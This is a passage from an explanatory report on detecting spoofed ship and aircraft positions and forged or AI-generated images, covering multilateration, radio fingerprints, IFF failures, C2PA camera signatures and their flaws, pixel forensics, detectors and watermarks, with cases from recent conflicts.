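The team then looked for places where several ships' reported positions jumped in a related way at the same time, to distinguish crews who were deceived from crews who were faking their own positions. A transmitter on the shore affects every receiver in range, while a tanker that fakes its position changes only its own track. The ships in a typical cluster came from 30 flag states, so they were unlikely to be coordinating a lie. Of the 31 areas the team found, 13 match spoofing that others had documented, nine show a distinctive pattern but have no outside confirmation, and the evidence for the other nine is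 only suggestive.

In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships at the median port and no more than 1% at any port. Its detection rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the spoofing that took place.

On 21 January 2025, the track of the bulk carrier *Charmous* in the Red Sea jumped on to a straight line running out from Port Sudan, and at least 11 ships within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The false tracks lay on the same latitude as the one the *MSC Antonia* broadcast before it ran aground that May, matching it to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre. The same source had probably been operating for months, so a warning for the area would have been possible before the accident.

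The method misses displacements that stay under 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes, and attacks on a single ship. Like other residual tests, it can miss a slow drift. A false position that drifts from the true one at 2 knots is 37 kilometres wrong after ten hours, but on the open sea it might not break any rule.

A second simple check is whether one identity appears in two places at once. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* had broadcast two positions simultaneously on 27 August, one near the Bosporus and the other about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast. The Ukrainian news digest *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (h.ua, 2026) says an investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea using identical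 devices to send false positions. Six of them showed two positions at once.

FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), a reprint of a Korean news report, explains why a tanker would broadcast two positions at once. Turkey requires ships in the Bosporus to transmit their location, so some tankers briefly broadcast their real position there while the false broadcast continued. The false broadcasts also repeated exactly the same coordinates, although waves and currents move even an anchored ship slightly, and on several tankers the false position had frozen at 08:13 UTC. Ollie Ballinger, who tracks these ships, took this as a sign of shared devices and software.

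If messages with the same identifier report two different positions at the same time, at least one message is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which one or prove that anyone is lying. In the Georgia Tech study, Hamburg had an unusually high share of flagged ships (0.8%) because several ships there were using the same identification number (MMSI). If the name or call sign changes along with the position, a shared number is the more likely explanation.

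Both checks fail if the false track is continuous and unique. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026), which reprints an article from The i Paper, describes a manoeuvre called a handshake, in which a tanker drifts close to a fishing vessel, the two exchange AIS identities, and they sail apart. Neither track shows a jump, and each identity still appears in only one place.

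### Learned detectors for aircraft broadcasts

Fixed rules are also poor at detecting ADS-B attacks that change an aircraft's reported altitude or speed a little with every message. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, trained neural networks to detect these attacks. They assumed an attacker who controls the radio channel and so decides which messages the air traffic controller receives.

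The team trained the networks in three stages. The networks first learned to predict the next values in genuine flight data. This data came from the OpenSky Network, a community of volunteers who run receivers, and summarised each aircraft's state every ten seconds. The networks then learned from examples labelled genuine or tampered, with a separate network for each type of attack. The team made the tampered examples by inserting false values into recorded flights. Finally, it combined the networks into one classifier.

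The team measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of alarms that are real and R is the detection rate. A transformer, which compares all the messages in a sequence with one another, scored 94.3%. An xLSTM, which reads the messages in order and carries a memory forward, scored 98.9%. Earlier detectors had scored between 88.6% and 94% on an attack in which the reported speed drifts. Most of those had learned only from genuine traffic, so the comparison partly reflects the benefit of seeing labelled attacks. The xLSTM also coped with attacks that were missing from its training data.

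An F1 score depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the test sequences were attacks, and precision and recall were both 98.9%, the false alarm rate would be 1.1%. In real traffic with one attack in 10,000 sequences, the same detector would raise about 110 false alarms for every attack it detected, and a controller would soon stop trusting it.

The xLSTM also takes 7.26 seconds to respond, while the transformer takes 2.1. Ngamboé and colleagues note that air traffic radars refresh every 5 to 12 seconds, so the delay is tolerable for some of them. But an airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres during the xLSTM's delay.

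An attacker can rebroadcast the recorded track of a real flight under another identity. All the values then look normal because an aircraft actually flew that path, so the receiver has to examine something other than the content of the messages to detect the attack.

### Where the signal came from

A ship's reported position can be checked against the location of the antennas that received its message. AIS uses very high frequency radio, which does not travel far beyond the horizon. According to SkyTruth (2023), a group that monitors the environment using satellite data, 99% of the messages that shore antennas receive come from within 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres). Early in 2023, the tankers *Ginza* and *Tivy Gold* reported positions in the western Black Sea, but an antenna about 400 miles to the north-east, in the Kerch Strait, was receiving their messages. The reported positions were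 therefore false, and the ships had to be near Kerch. SkyTruth could not locate a third tanker, the *Katsuyama*, in this way, perhaps because the Kerch antenna had stopped working.

Several receivers with synchronised clocks can locate the transmitter much more precisely, using a method called multilateration. If receivers i and j pick up the same message at times tᵢ and tⱼ, then

c·(tᵢ − tⱼ) = ‖x − rᵢ‖ − ‖x − rⱼ‖

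where x is the transmitter's position, rᵢ and rⱼ are the receivers' positions and c is the speed of light. The time of transmission cancels out, so the sender does not have to cooperate or have an accurate clock. Each pair of receivers narrows the transmitter's position to a curve on the water. Three receivers are usually enough to locate a ship, and four to locate an aircraft, whose height is also unknown.

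Suppose two receivers stand 20 kilometres apart on the coast and a boat reports a position equally far from both. Its message should reach them at the same moment. If the transmitter is actually 5 kilometres from one receiver and 18 from the other, the message reaches the nearer one 43 microseconds earlier. An error of 0.1 microseconds in the clocks would change the calculated difference in distance by only 30 metres, too little to hide the false position.

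Multilateration can detect a false position whether the crew is lying or has itself been deceived, and in the second case it also provides the true position. It doesn't show why the broadcast was wrong. It needs several receivers within range, and *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* notes that the open sea lacks such coverage. The receivers also often set their clocks by satellite navigation, so a spoofer who shifts one receiver's clock by a microsecond adds a 300-metre error to every comparison that includes it.

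### Colluding transmitters

An attacker with one transmitter normally cannot match the arrival times that a signal from the false position would produce at three or four well-placed receivers, but one with several transmitters can aim one at each receiver and time the copies so that they seem to come from a single point. It might seem that the receivers could prevent this by sending the ship a random challenge from several directions and timing its answer.

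Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that no such procedure is secure against colluding attackers if the honest device differs from them only in its position. A simplified case with two stations on a line shows why. Station V₁ is at 0 kilometres, V₂ is at 20, and a boat is supposed to be at 10. Each station sends half of a challenge, timed so that both halves reach the boat together. The boat combines them and replies. A signal takes 33.3 microseconds to travel 10 kilometres, so the reply should reach V₁ 66.7 microseconds after V₁ sent its half.

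Suppose there is no boat and two attackers wait instead, one at 5 kilometres and the other at 15. Each intercepts the half coming from the nearer station and forwards a copy to the other attacker. The half from V₂ reaches the attacker at 15 kilometres after 16.7 microseconds and the attacker at 5 kilometres after 50. The attacker at 5 kilometres then has both halves, computes the reply and sends it to V₁, where it arrives after 66.7 microseconds, exactly on time. The other attacker does the same for V₂. The same argument works in three dimensions, because an attacker on the straight path between a station and the supposed position never loses time by forwarding a message.

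The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the attackers have a device on the path from every station, and that they can forward messages and compute the answer without delay. In practice, each microsecond of processing makes the boat seem up to 300 metres farther away. The theorem also assumes that the attackers can copy everything they receive. Chandran and colleagues showed that secure verification is possible if the stations send bursts of random data too large for the attackers to store and pass on in full.

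The result also assumes that the honest device has no secret. If the boat holds a key that the attackers lack, they cannot compute its answer. But the key does not help against a crew that lies about its own position, because the crew can share it with accomplices.

### Radio fingerprints

Even two transponders of the same model differ slightly in frequency, how quickly their power rises and how precisely they encode each bit. A receiver can store these traits when there is good reason to trust the broadcast identity, then compare later messages with them.

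A transmitter's frequency error can help identify it. AIS transmits at about 162 megahertz, so a crystal that is wrong by one part in a million shifts the signal by 162 hertz. A ship moving at 10 metres a second adds a Doppler shift of about 5 hertz, too little to hide the crystal's error. Doppler shift is a bigger problem with aircraft. At ADS-B's 1,090 megahertz, the same crystal error shifts the signal by 1,090 hertz, while an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second towards the receiver adds about 900. The receiver has to subtract the expected Doppler shift before comparing frequencies, using a reported speed that may be false.

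A fingerprint match suggests that the same device sent both messages. It doesn't verify the position, so a tanker that broadcasts a false position through its own transponder passes the check, as does a ship with a spoofed GPS receiver. Fingerprints are more useful against impostors and against the "handshake", where an identity moves from one ship's transponder to another's.

The method produces false alarms when a transponder warms up, ages or is repaired. Accuracy achieved in the laboratory also tends to fall on another day or with another receiver, because the classifier has partly learned the surroundings the signals travelled through. A software-defined radio, which generates its signal by computer, can copy another transmitter's frequency error. Copying every trait at once is harder, and how much harder depends on how finely the receiver measures them.

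### Comparing AIS with satellite radar

Another approach is to look for the ship at the position it broadcasts. The European Sentinel-1 satellites carry synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed image. The radar works at night and through cloud, and a steel ship appears as a bright spot on dark water.

Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth built software that extracts these spots and matches them with AIS positions from the same time. It looks for ships longer than 80 metres that the radar repeatedly fails to find. The *Tivy Gold*, which is 176 metres long, was missing from eleven images in early 2023 while it reported positions within the area they covered. It appeared normally before, between and after the periods of false reporting. If the radar overlooked one such ship in ten, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing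 it in all eleven images would be one in 100 billion.

Matching broadcast positions to radar detections has to allow for the radar showing moving ships in the wrong place. A ship travelling at 5 metres a second towards or away from the satellite can appear roughly half a kilometre from its true position, shifted along the satellite's track. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this will also miss small falsifications of the broadcast position.

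Global Fishing Watch used satellite images to investigate the false warships. Its analysts found a pattern that distinguished the AIS messages of the nine Swedish vessels from genuine broadcasts, and searched a worldwide database for it. The search returned nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, over about eleven months. The analysts had satellite images taken at the right moment for 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, and none showed a ship at the false position. As a control, they checked the same 15 vessels at times when their messages lacked the pattern, and found a ship at the reported position every time.

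In one of these images, a 100-metre American survey ship was missing from its reported position, while two Norwegian trawlers of 27 and 35 metres were clearly visible nearby. The other 80 or so vessels remain suspected cases. Global Fishing Watch did not publish the pattern, and a forger who discovered it could remove it.

In June 2021, forged AIS signals showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed both docked in Odesa. A few days later, HMS *Defender* did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. A military system that relied on AIS alone could have taken the forged voyage for a provocation too.

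The satellites pass over a given place in Europe only about every other day, so comparing broadcast positions with their images suits investigators better than a drone that must act within seconds. A forger can look up the satellites' orbits and keep each false track short enough to fall between passes. For one suspected track, which put an American destroyer inside Russian waters, Global Fishing Watch had no image to compare with it.

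Radar images show a ship's approximate size but little else. That may be enough to expose a handshake if a 180-metre ship is broadcasting the identity of a small fishing boat, but not if two tankers of similar size have exchanged identities. Optical images show more detail, sometimes enough to recognise a particular ship. In *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet*, Hastings, Hasani and Goh (2026) recognised the tanker *New Konk* in satellite pictures of a bay on the East China Sea, where it had remained while its AIS signal placed it off southern China. Both checks depend on the images being genuine.

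The patrol drone can make the same comparison on the spot by pointing its camera or radar at the reported position. If the water there is in clear view and empty, the broadcast is wrong. A boat with no broadcast is much weaker evidence that something is wrong, because small boats are often not required to carry AIS.

### Why signing every broadcast is difficult

Digital signatures would stop anyone without a valid key from inventing ships, but the messages are too short to carry them. An AIS position report has 168 bits, a Bluetooth Remote ID message has 200, and an ADS-B message has 112, of which 56 hold the content. A common compact signature is 512 bits long, so signing an AIS report would make it about four times as long. Radio channels in busy waters are already crowded, and SkyTruth notes that the number of messages there interferes with satellite reception.

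Galileo avoided long signatures by sending short tags and releasing the keys later, and researchers have proposed the same for ADS-B. This again requires a trusted clock. Many AIS and ADS-B units get the time from satellite navigation, so a spoofer could attack the clock and the position together. For Remote ID, the internet standards body IETF has published a format that spreads a signature over several messages. A receiver that misses one may have to wait for the next set.

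Ships and aircraft keep their equipment for decades. Until every transponder can sign its messages, receivers have to accept unsigned ones, so an attacker can send a false message without a signature. Receivers could treat unsigned messages as less reliable, but during the transition most honest traffic would be unsigned too.

Somebody also has to issue the keys, replace them and cancel those of stolen transponders, in a way that receivers in every country accept. The obvious issuer is the state whose flag a ship flies. According to h.ua, more than 80 vessels moved to the Russian flag between July and September 2026. Under this arrangement, each would have needed a new certificate from Russia. A state could also issue valid keys for ships that do not exist.

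Even with a perfect key system, the *Pirop* would have signed both of its positions.

### Why an unanswered IFF query does not identify an enemy

Armed forces use cryptography to identify aircraft and ships. In identification friend or foe (IFF), one side sends a radio query and the other side's transponder replies automatically. Mode 5, the current NATO standard, encrypts both the query and the reply with secret keys that the two sides share and change regularly. The encryption also depends on the time of day, so a recorded reply soon stops working. Military systems can do this because a limited group of allies controls the equipment and the keys, whereas AIS and ADS-B have to work between parties with no prior arrangement.

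A valid Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that a transponder with current keys answered, but that transponder may be on another aircraft. A hostile aircraft could relay the query to a friendly one and send back its answer. The relay delays the reply, so the reply seems to come from farther away than the radar echo. If the friendly aircraft is 30 kilometres from the hostile one, the difference is 30 kilometres. A captured transponder with working keys would pass as friendly until the keys expired.

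A missing reply is much weaker evidence. The transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's keys, or the aircraft's own body may block the antenna. Civil aircraft cannot answer Mode 5 queries. Suppose an area contains 95 friendly and 5 hostile military aircraft, 5% of friendly transponders fail to reply, and no hostile aircraft replies. On average, 4.75 friendly aircraft and 5 hostile ones stay silent, so almost half of the silent aircraft are friendly. Repeating the query does not help if the transponder is broken.

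On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying towards the battery. The operators, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply.

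The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. It concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and that the crew received no warning. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its operators could not see the wider airspace picture available to other units. The Tornado's IFF used Mode 4, the encrypted predecessor of Mode 5, but stronger encryption would not have helped because a failed transponder cannot reply.

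Friendly aircraft outnumbered hostile ones by far more than in the example above. A task force of the US Defense Science Board later compared 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft with nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so few enemies in the air, a silent aircraft was much more likely to be a friend with a faulty transponder than an enemy.

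## How can a system tell whether an image is a genuine, unaltered recording?

Satellite pictures exposed several of the false ship positions described above, but only because the pictures were genuine. Someone can falsify image evidence by editing a photograph, generating an image with AI, or attaching a false date or place to a real photograph.

A forgery from the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran combined several of these. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction. The site was actually a US naval base in Bahrain. DW's *Fact check* (2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture dated 10 February 2025. The "after" image was an AI-altered version of the same scene. The post drew more than 950,000 views.

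A program that counts damaged buildings would have needed to reject that picture before analysing it. If the camera signs its images, the program can check the signature. Otherwise it has to look for traces of editing in the pixels, or compare the picture with others of the same place.

### How a camera signs a picture

The main standard for signing images comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and several camera makers. A camera that follows it attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to each file. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest contains assertions (statements about how someone made or changed the image), a claim that ties the assertions together, and a signature on the claim.

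One assertion has to contain a hash, a short number computed from the bytes of the file. If B stands for those bytes, the camera computes

h = Hash(B)

s = Sign(k, claim), where the claim covers h

Here k is a private key stored in the camera. A checking program, or validator, tests the signature s with the matching public key, then recomputes the hash from the file it received and compares it with h. If anyone has changed even one pixel, the hashes will differ.

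Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so the validator must also check whose key it is. The manifest includes a certificate from a certificate authority, which vouches that the key belongs to a particular maker's camera. The validator trusts the certificate only if it leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers check websites in much the same way. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own manifest and keeps the earlier one, so the record continues after a picture is cropped.

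A valid signature proves that a trusted key signed the record and that nobody has since changed the protected bytes. C2PA says that its credentials do not show whether the recorded information is true.

Some bytes in an image file may also be unprotected. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the GPS location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. A validator did not detect the change and displayed the false location. The standard allows some bytes to be left unprotected so that people can remove their location for privacy. Protecting the location would stop this kind of tampering, but not satellite spoofing.

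The date has a similar weakness. A trusted time-stamping service can certify that a file existed at a certain moment, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace the time stamp undetected because the signed data doesn't refer to it. The attacker could give last week's picture of a harbour a new date.

To prove that a picture is recent, the camera has to sign it together with something nobody could have known earlier, just as a photograph of today's newspaper cannot date from yesterday. Apple announced a feature called Reference Image in September 2026. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the sensor signs an earliest possible capture time together with the pixels, and the phone obtains a latest possible time soon afterwards. The patrol drone could do something similar if its ground station sent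 it a new random number every minute and the camera signed that number with each frame.

### A signed photograph of a screen

If someone displays a generated image on a screen and photographs it with a signing camera, the hash, certificate and signature will all be valid.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is designed to detect photographs of screens by recording depth information with each picture, which shows whether the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026 it works only for still photographs, so it could not protect a video feed. Sony says that it verifies how a photo was made, not whether the claim about its subject is true. For example, a decoy boat is three-dimensional, so the depth check would not reveal that it is a decoy. According to Gregory, Apple's technical description does not specify whether its checks test for photographed screens.

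A harbour seen from the air has little measurable depth, so a check for flatness might reject genuine pictures from the drone. Focus would be a better test, because a screen that fills the frame is usually a few metres away at most, while the harbour is hundreds of metres away. Photographed screens are a bigger problem in pictures that other people submit, since it would be difficult to hold a screen in front of a flying drone.

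### How a Nikon camera came to sign forgeries

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6 III camera that included the company's first signing service. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure mode can merge a new shot with one already on the memory card, and the camera signed the result even if the earlier shot came from a camera without signing. *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (PetaPixel, 2025) reports that Horshack merged such a shot with a black frame and that the result passed an official online verification tool. He later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. This was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen, so a test for photographed screens would not have detected it.

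Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Later that month it told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers also lost their proof of provenance. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this did not end the problem. A camera kept its certificate and could keep signing images until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available validators also did not check by default whether a maker had revoked a certificate. The forgeries failed validation when Horshack forced the validators to make that check.

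Golaszewski and colleagues say the camera's certificate was revoked in November 2025. In their April 2026 report, one validator still accepted the forged image and another rejected it, but neither flagged the revocation. The signing service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Checking whether a certificate has been revoked is especially hard for a machine that works offline, because the C2PA specification allows the check only through an online query to the certificate authority. The specification makes this check optional and forbids lists of revoked certificates, although a drone could load such a list before take-off. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists would also protect privacy better, and they recommend making the check compulsory.

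Nikon's flaw was not unique. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA currently awards.

Apple has tried to reduce the amount of software that handles an image before it is signed. Each camera sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. In Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any other part of the phone can alter them. Apple also uses a private AI model to score whether the data have the physical characteristics of its sensors' output. If pictures from one sensor drift too far from those characteristics, Apple can revoke all of that sensor's images.

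### Pictures that lose their signature

An attacker who cannot forge a signature can delete it. C2PA acknowledges that its standard offers no protection against the complete removal of a manifest. Many pictures also lose their manifest by accident. When a social media platform resizes a photograph, it changes the bytes, so the old hash no longer matches, and many platforms discard the manifest altogether. According to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reporters posted a signed, AI-generated video to eight platforms, and none of them kept the credentials or let users see them.

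Platforms have since become somewhat better at reading the marks AI companies attach to their output. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The rates differ partly because platforms look for different data. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which dates Indicator's audit to March 2026, reports that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA record but not Google's.

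A lost manifest can sometimes be recovered. NSA (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with partner agencies, describes two backups: an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest, and a fingerprint, which is a summary of the picture's appearance that survives small changes. Fingerprints match only approximately, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. If the file has been resized, the hash in the recovered manifest will not match it, so someone still has to decide whether the file differs from the original only in size.

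Genuine signed images can fail validation for other reasons. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates.

The meaning of a missing signature depends on where the picture came from. A drone operator can require a signature on every frame from the drone's own camera and reject any frame without one. For a picture from the internet, a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, because most pictures never had one. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that most phones do not sign images, and that provenance was not yet a factor in the Iran war.

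### Traces in the pixels

The oldest forensic checks look for traces that recording, saving and editing leave in the image itself. One of them uses the sensor's noise pattern. No two pixels on a sensor respond to light in quite the same way, so every picture from a camera contains the same faint pattern:

I = I₀·(1 + K) + N

Here I is the recorded brightness, I₀ is the brightness that a perfect sensor would record, K is the camera's fixed pattern and N is random noise. To estimate K, an analyst takes several dozen photographs from the camera, subtracts a smoothed copy of each one and averages what remains, which cancels most of the random noise. The analyst then measures how strongly the noise in the questioned picture correlates with K.

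The correlation is usually weak, but it can be detected over many pixels. Over n pixels, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore ten standard deviations from zero in a picture of one million pixels, which is overwhelming evidence. In an area of 100 by 100 pixels, the same correlation is only one standard deviation from zero and could easily be due to chance. This makes the method much better at linking a whole picture to a camera than at finding a small edit.

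Goljan, Fridrich and Filler tested matching photographs to cameras by their sensor noise pattern in 2009, using more than a million photographs from 6,896 cameras. The method missed 2.4% of true matches and produced a false match in about one comparison in 42,000. Phones now merge several exposures and correct them in software, which disturbs the noise pattern. An attacker with enough photographs from a camera can also estimate its pattern and add it to a forgery.

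JPEG compression can also leave traces of editing. The format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If a camera uses a step of 5 for one pattern, the strengths are 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on. If someone then edits the picture and saves it with a step of 3, these become 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30, with gaps at 3, 12, 18 and 27, which hardly ever occur. An object pasted in from an uncompressed picture would not have these gaps. People often save a picture twice for innocent reasons, so the gaps are suspicious only if one part of the picture has them and another does not. Heavy compression afterwards can erase them.

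If a forger enlarges an object before pasting it in, the editing software has to calculate new pixels from their neighbours. When it doubles the width by simple averaging, every second pixel in a row is the mean of the pixels on either side. Ordinary photographs lack this regularity, so testing for it can reveal the edit. The test is less useful for satellite pictures, because companies usually resample the whole image to fit a map before they deliver it. This resampling also disturbs the sensor's noise pattern.

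Shadows survive both compression and resizing. On level ground, an object of height H casts a shadow of length

L = H/tan(e)

where e is the sun's height above the horizon, which depends on the date, time and place. At noon in Bahrain, the sun is about 49 degrees high on 10 February and 56 degrees high on 1 March. A 20-metre mast casts a shadow of about 17 metres on the first date and 13 on the second. An analyst could use this to test a picture that somebody had made from a February image and dated to March, unless the forger had redrawn the shadows. The time of day has to be accurate, because an error of an hour could account for nearly half of the difference.

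### Detectors of generated images

A fully generated image has no camera noise and may contain no pasted objects. Researchers therefore train neural networks to distinguish real images from generated ones, using large collections of both. These detectors often do very well on images from the generators they were trained on, but much worse on images from other generators.

In 2025, Chandra and colleagues published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test built from suspected fakes that had circulated online in 2024. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine image, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leading open-source image detectors had an AUC 45% lower than on earlier tests. Commercial detectors and those retrained on the new images did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

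*A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, a 2025 conference paper, tested nine detectors on generated images that people had found hard to tell from real ones. Almost all of the detectors classified most of these images as real.

Compression can mislead a detector if the real and generated images it was trained on were compressed differently. Grommelt and colleagues (2024) showed that, in a popular training collection, the real photographs were JPEG files while the generated images were stored in a lossless format. The detectors had partly learned to recognise compression, so compressing a generated image made them more likely to classify it as real. Removing this difference from the training data made the detectors more robust to compression and raised their accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points. Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 detectors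 on images that had passed through social media several times or been redigitised, for example by photographing them, and found that these ordinary changes still caused serious difficulty.

Generators have improved since those tests, and so have some detectors, so the scores may not apply to images made in late 2026. Investigators treat detector results as hints. When DW checked a supposed satellite picture of burning oil fields in Qatar, a detector called ImageWhisperer rated it likely AI-generated, with 73% confidence. DW warned that such tools are known to produce false positives.

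In war, false alarms can discredit real evidence. After the strike that killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, opposition media and diaspora accounts dismissed verified pictures of the casualties as AI-generated or recycled, according to Alimardani. They used no forensic method and based the accusation on impressions such as the lighting being "too good".

### Watermarks

A company that runs an image generator can make its images much easier to detect by marking them. Google's SynthID slightly changes the pixels of each image in a way that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. Unlike a manifest, this watermark is part of the picture, so deleting the metadata does not remove it.

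Watermarks helped to expose fake images of the Iran war. Chopra (2026) reports in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that the news agency AFP found the SynthID watermark in a picture that appeared to show a strike on a painted silhouette of an aircraft. But a company can mark only the images that its own tools make. A forger can avoid the watermark by running an openly available model on a private computer.

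Suppose half the pictures a system receives are fake, and 40% of the fakes come from generators whose watermarks it can always detect. If it finds no watermark in a picture, the probability that the picture is fake falls only from 50% to 37.5%. If forgers know about the check and avoid those generators, the probability stays at 50%.

Finding a watermark is stronger evidence, but it can still mislead. Google also marks photographs edited with some of its AI tools, so a real scene with a small correction may carry the same mark as an invented one. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them disputed. Google then updated the tool.

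### Comparing satellite pictures

Fact-checkers exposed most of the forged satellite pictures with simpler methods. The table lists four fakes from the Iran war and one from a militant attack in Niger.

| What the picture was supposed to show | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Destroyed American radar in Qatar | Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain, with vehicles in identical positions |
| Burning oil fields in Qatar | Visible watermark from Google's Gemini |
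| Explosions at Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery | Repeated smoke plumes, all at nearly the same stage, over a real layout of oil tanks |
| Strike on a painted aircraft in Iran | Meaningless coordinates and a SynthID watermark |
| Terminal on fire at Niamey airport, Niger | The satellite company Vantor's own pictures of the airport |

Comparing an image with an archive works because AI tools make it easy to add damage to a real picture, and a forger who does this usually leaves small, temporary details unchanged. If a car park holds 20 cars and each has an even chance of being in the same place at a later date, the chance that all 20 will be is about one in a million. The real odds are less extreme, because some cars stay parked for months and neighbours may leave together, but an exact match in every vehicle is still very hard to explain as coincidence.

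A program could make the same comparison by aligning a new picture with older ones and looking for vehicles, waves or clouds that should have changed but have not. The check fails if the forger starts from a picture that is missing from the archive or also replaces the vehicles.

An image from a second provider is stronger evidence, because editing one company's picture does not change what another company's satellite records. In Niger, Vantor's images helped confirm that the pictures of the burning terminal were false. But the second image needs to be recent and detailed enough to show the supposed damage. Images from Europe's public Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres across, which can show a large smoke plume but not a damaged radar or individual cars.

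An event may have happened even if a picture of it is fake. Iran did attack the base in Bahrain, and genuine pictures from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. A system that rejected the forged picture and then recorded the base as intact would have been wrong.

During the war, independent pictures became harder to get. Planet Labs extended the delay on its high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Both companies said they were not acting on government orders. DW says such restrictions are meant to keep the images from being used to choose military targets.

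The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks. With a two-week delay, a picture of the first day's damage would have reached the public only after those two weeks. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said the restrictions significantly delayed verification. An archive can still show that a forger reused an old picture, but not what a site looks like today.

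A system also needs to check that the supplier is who it claims to be. The picture of Ras Laffan came from an account on X that used the name and stolen logos of MizarVision, a real satellite intelligence company in Shanghai. A signature from the company would have distinguished its images from the impostor's, because the impostor could not copy the company's private key.

A signature would have been less useful against a false picture that came through a real supplier. *Der Spiegel* removed several very likely AI-generated images from its coverage of Iran. They had come from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. If Abaca Press had signed everything it distributed, it would have signed these too.

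### Forged images and automated analysis

In all of these cases the forged pictures deceived people. There appears to be no public record of a forged satellite image misleading an automated military or intelligence system. Such cases might well stay secret, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that none has happened. *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (Ibrahim, 2026) argues that AI already influences decisions from insurance claims to drone strikes, many of which depend on images. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells image authentication, and the article argues for the technology but documents no attack.

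In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues trained a neural network to add or remove signs of lung cancer in CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images. They showed altered scans to three experienced radiologists without telling them about the changes. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in about 99% of the scans with added tumours and found no cancer in about 94% of the scans with tumours removed.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them a second set of scans. The radiologists still accepted about 60% of the added tumours as real and missed about 87% of the removals. A lung cancer screening model gave the wrong result for every scan with an added tumour.

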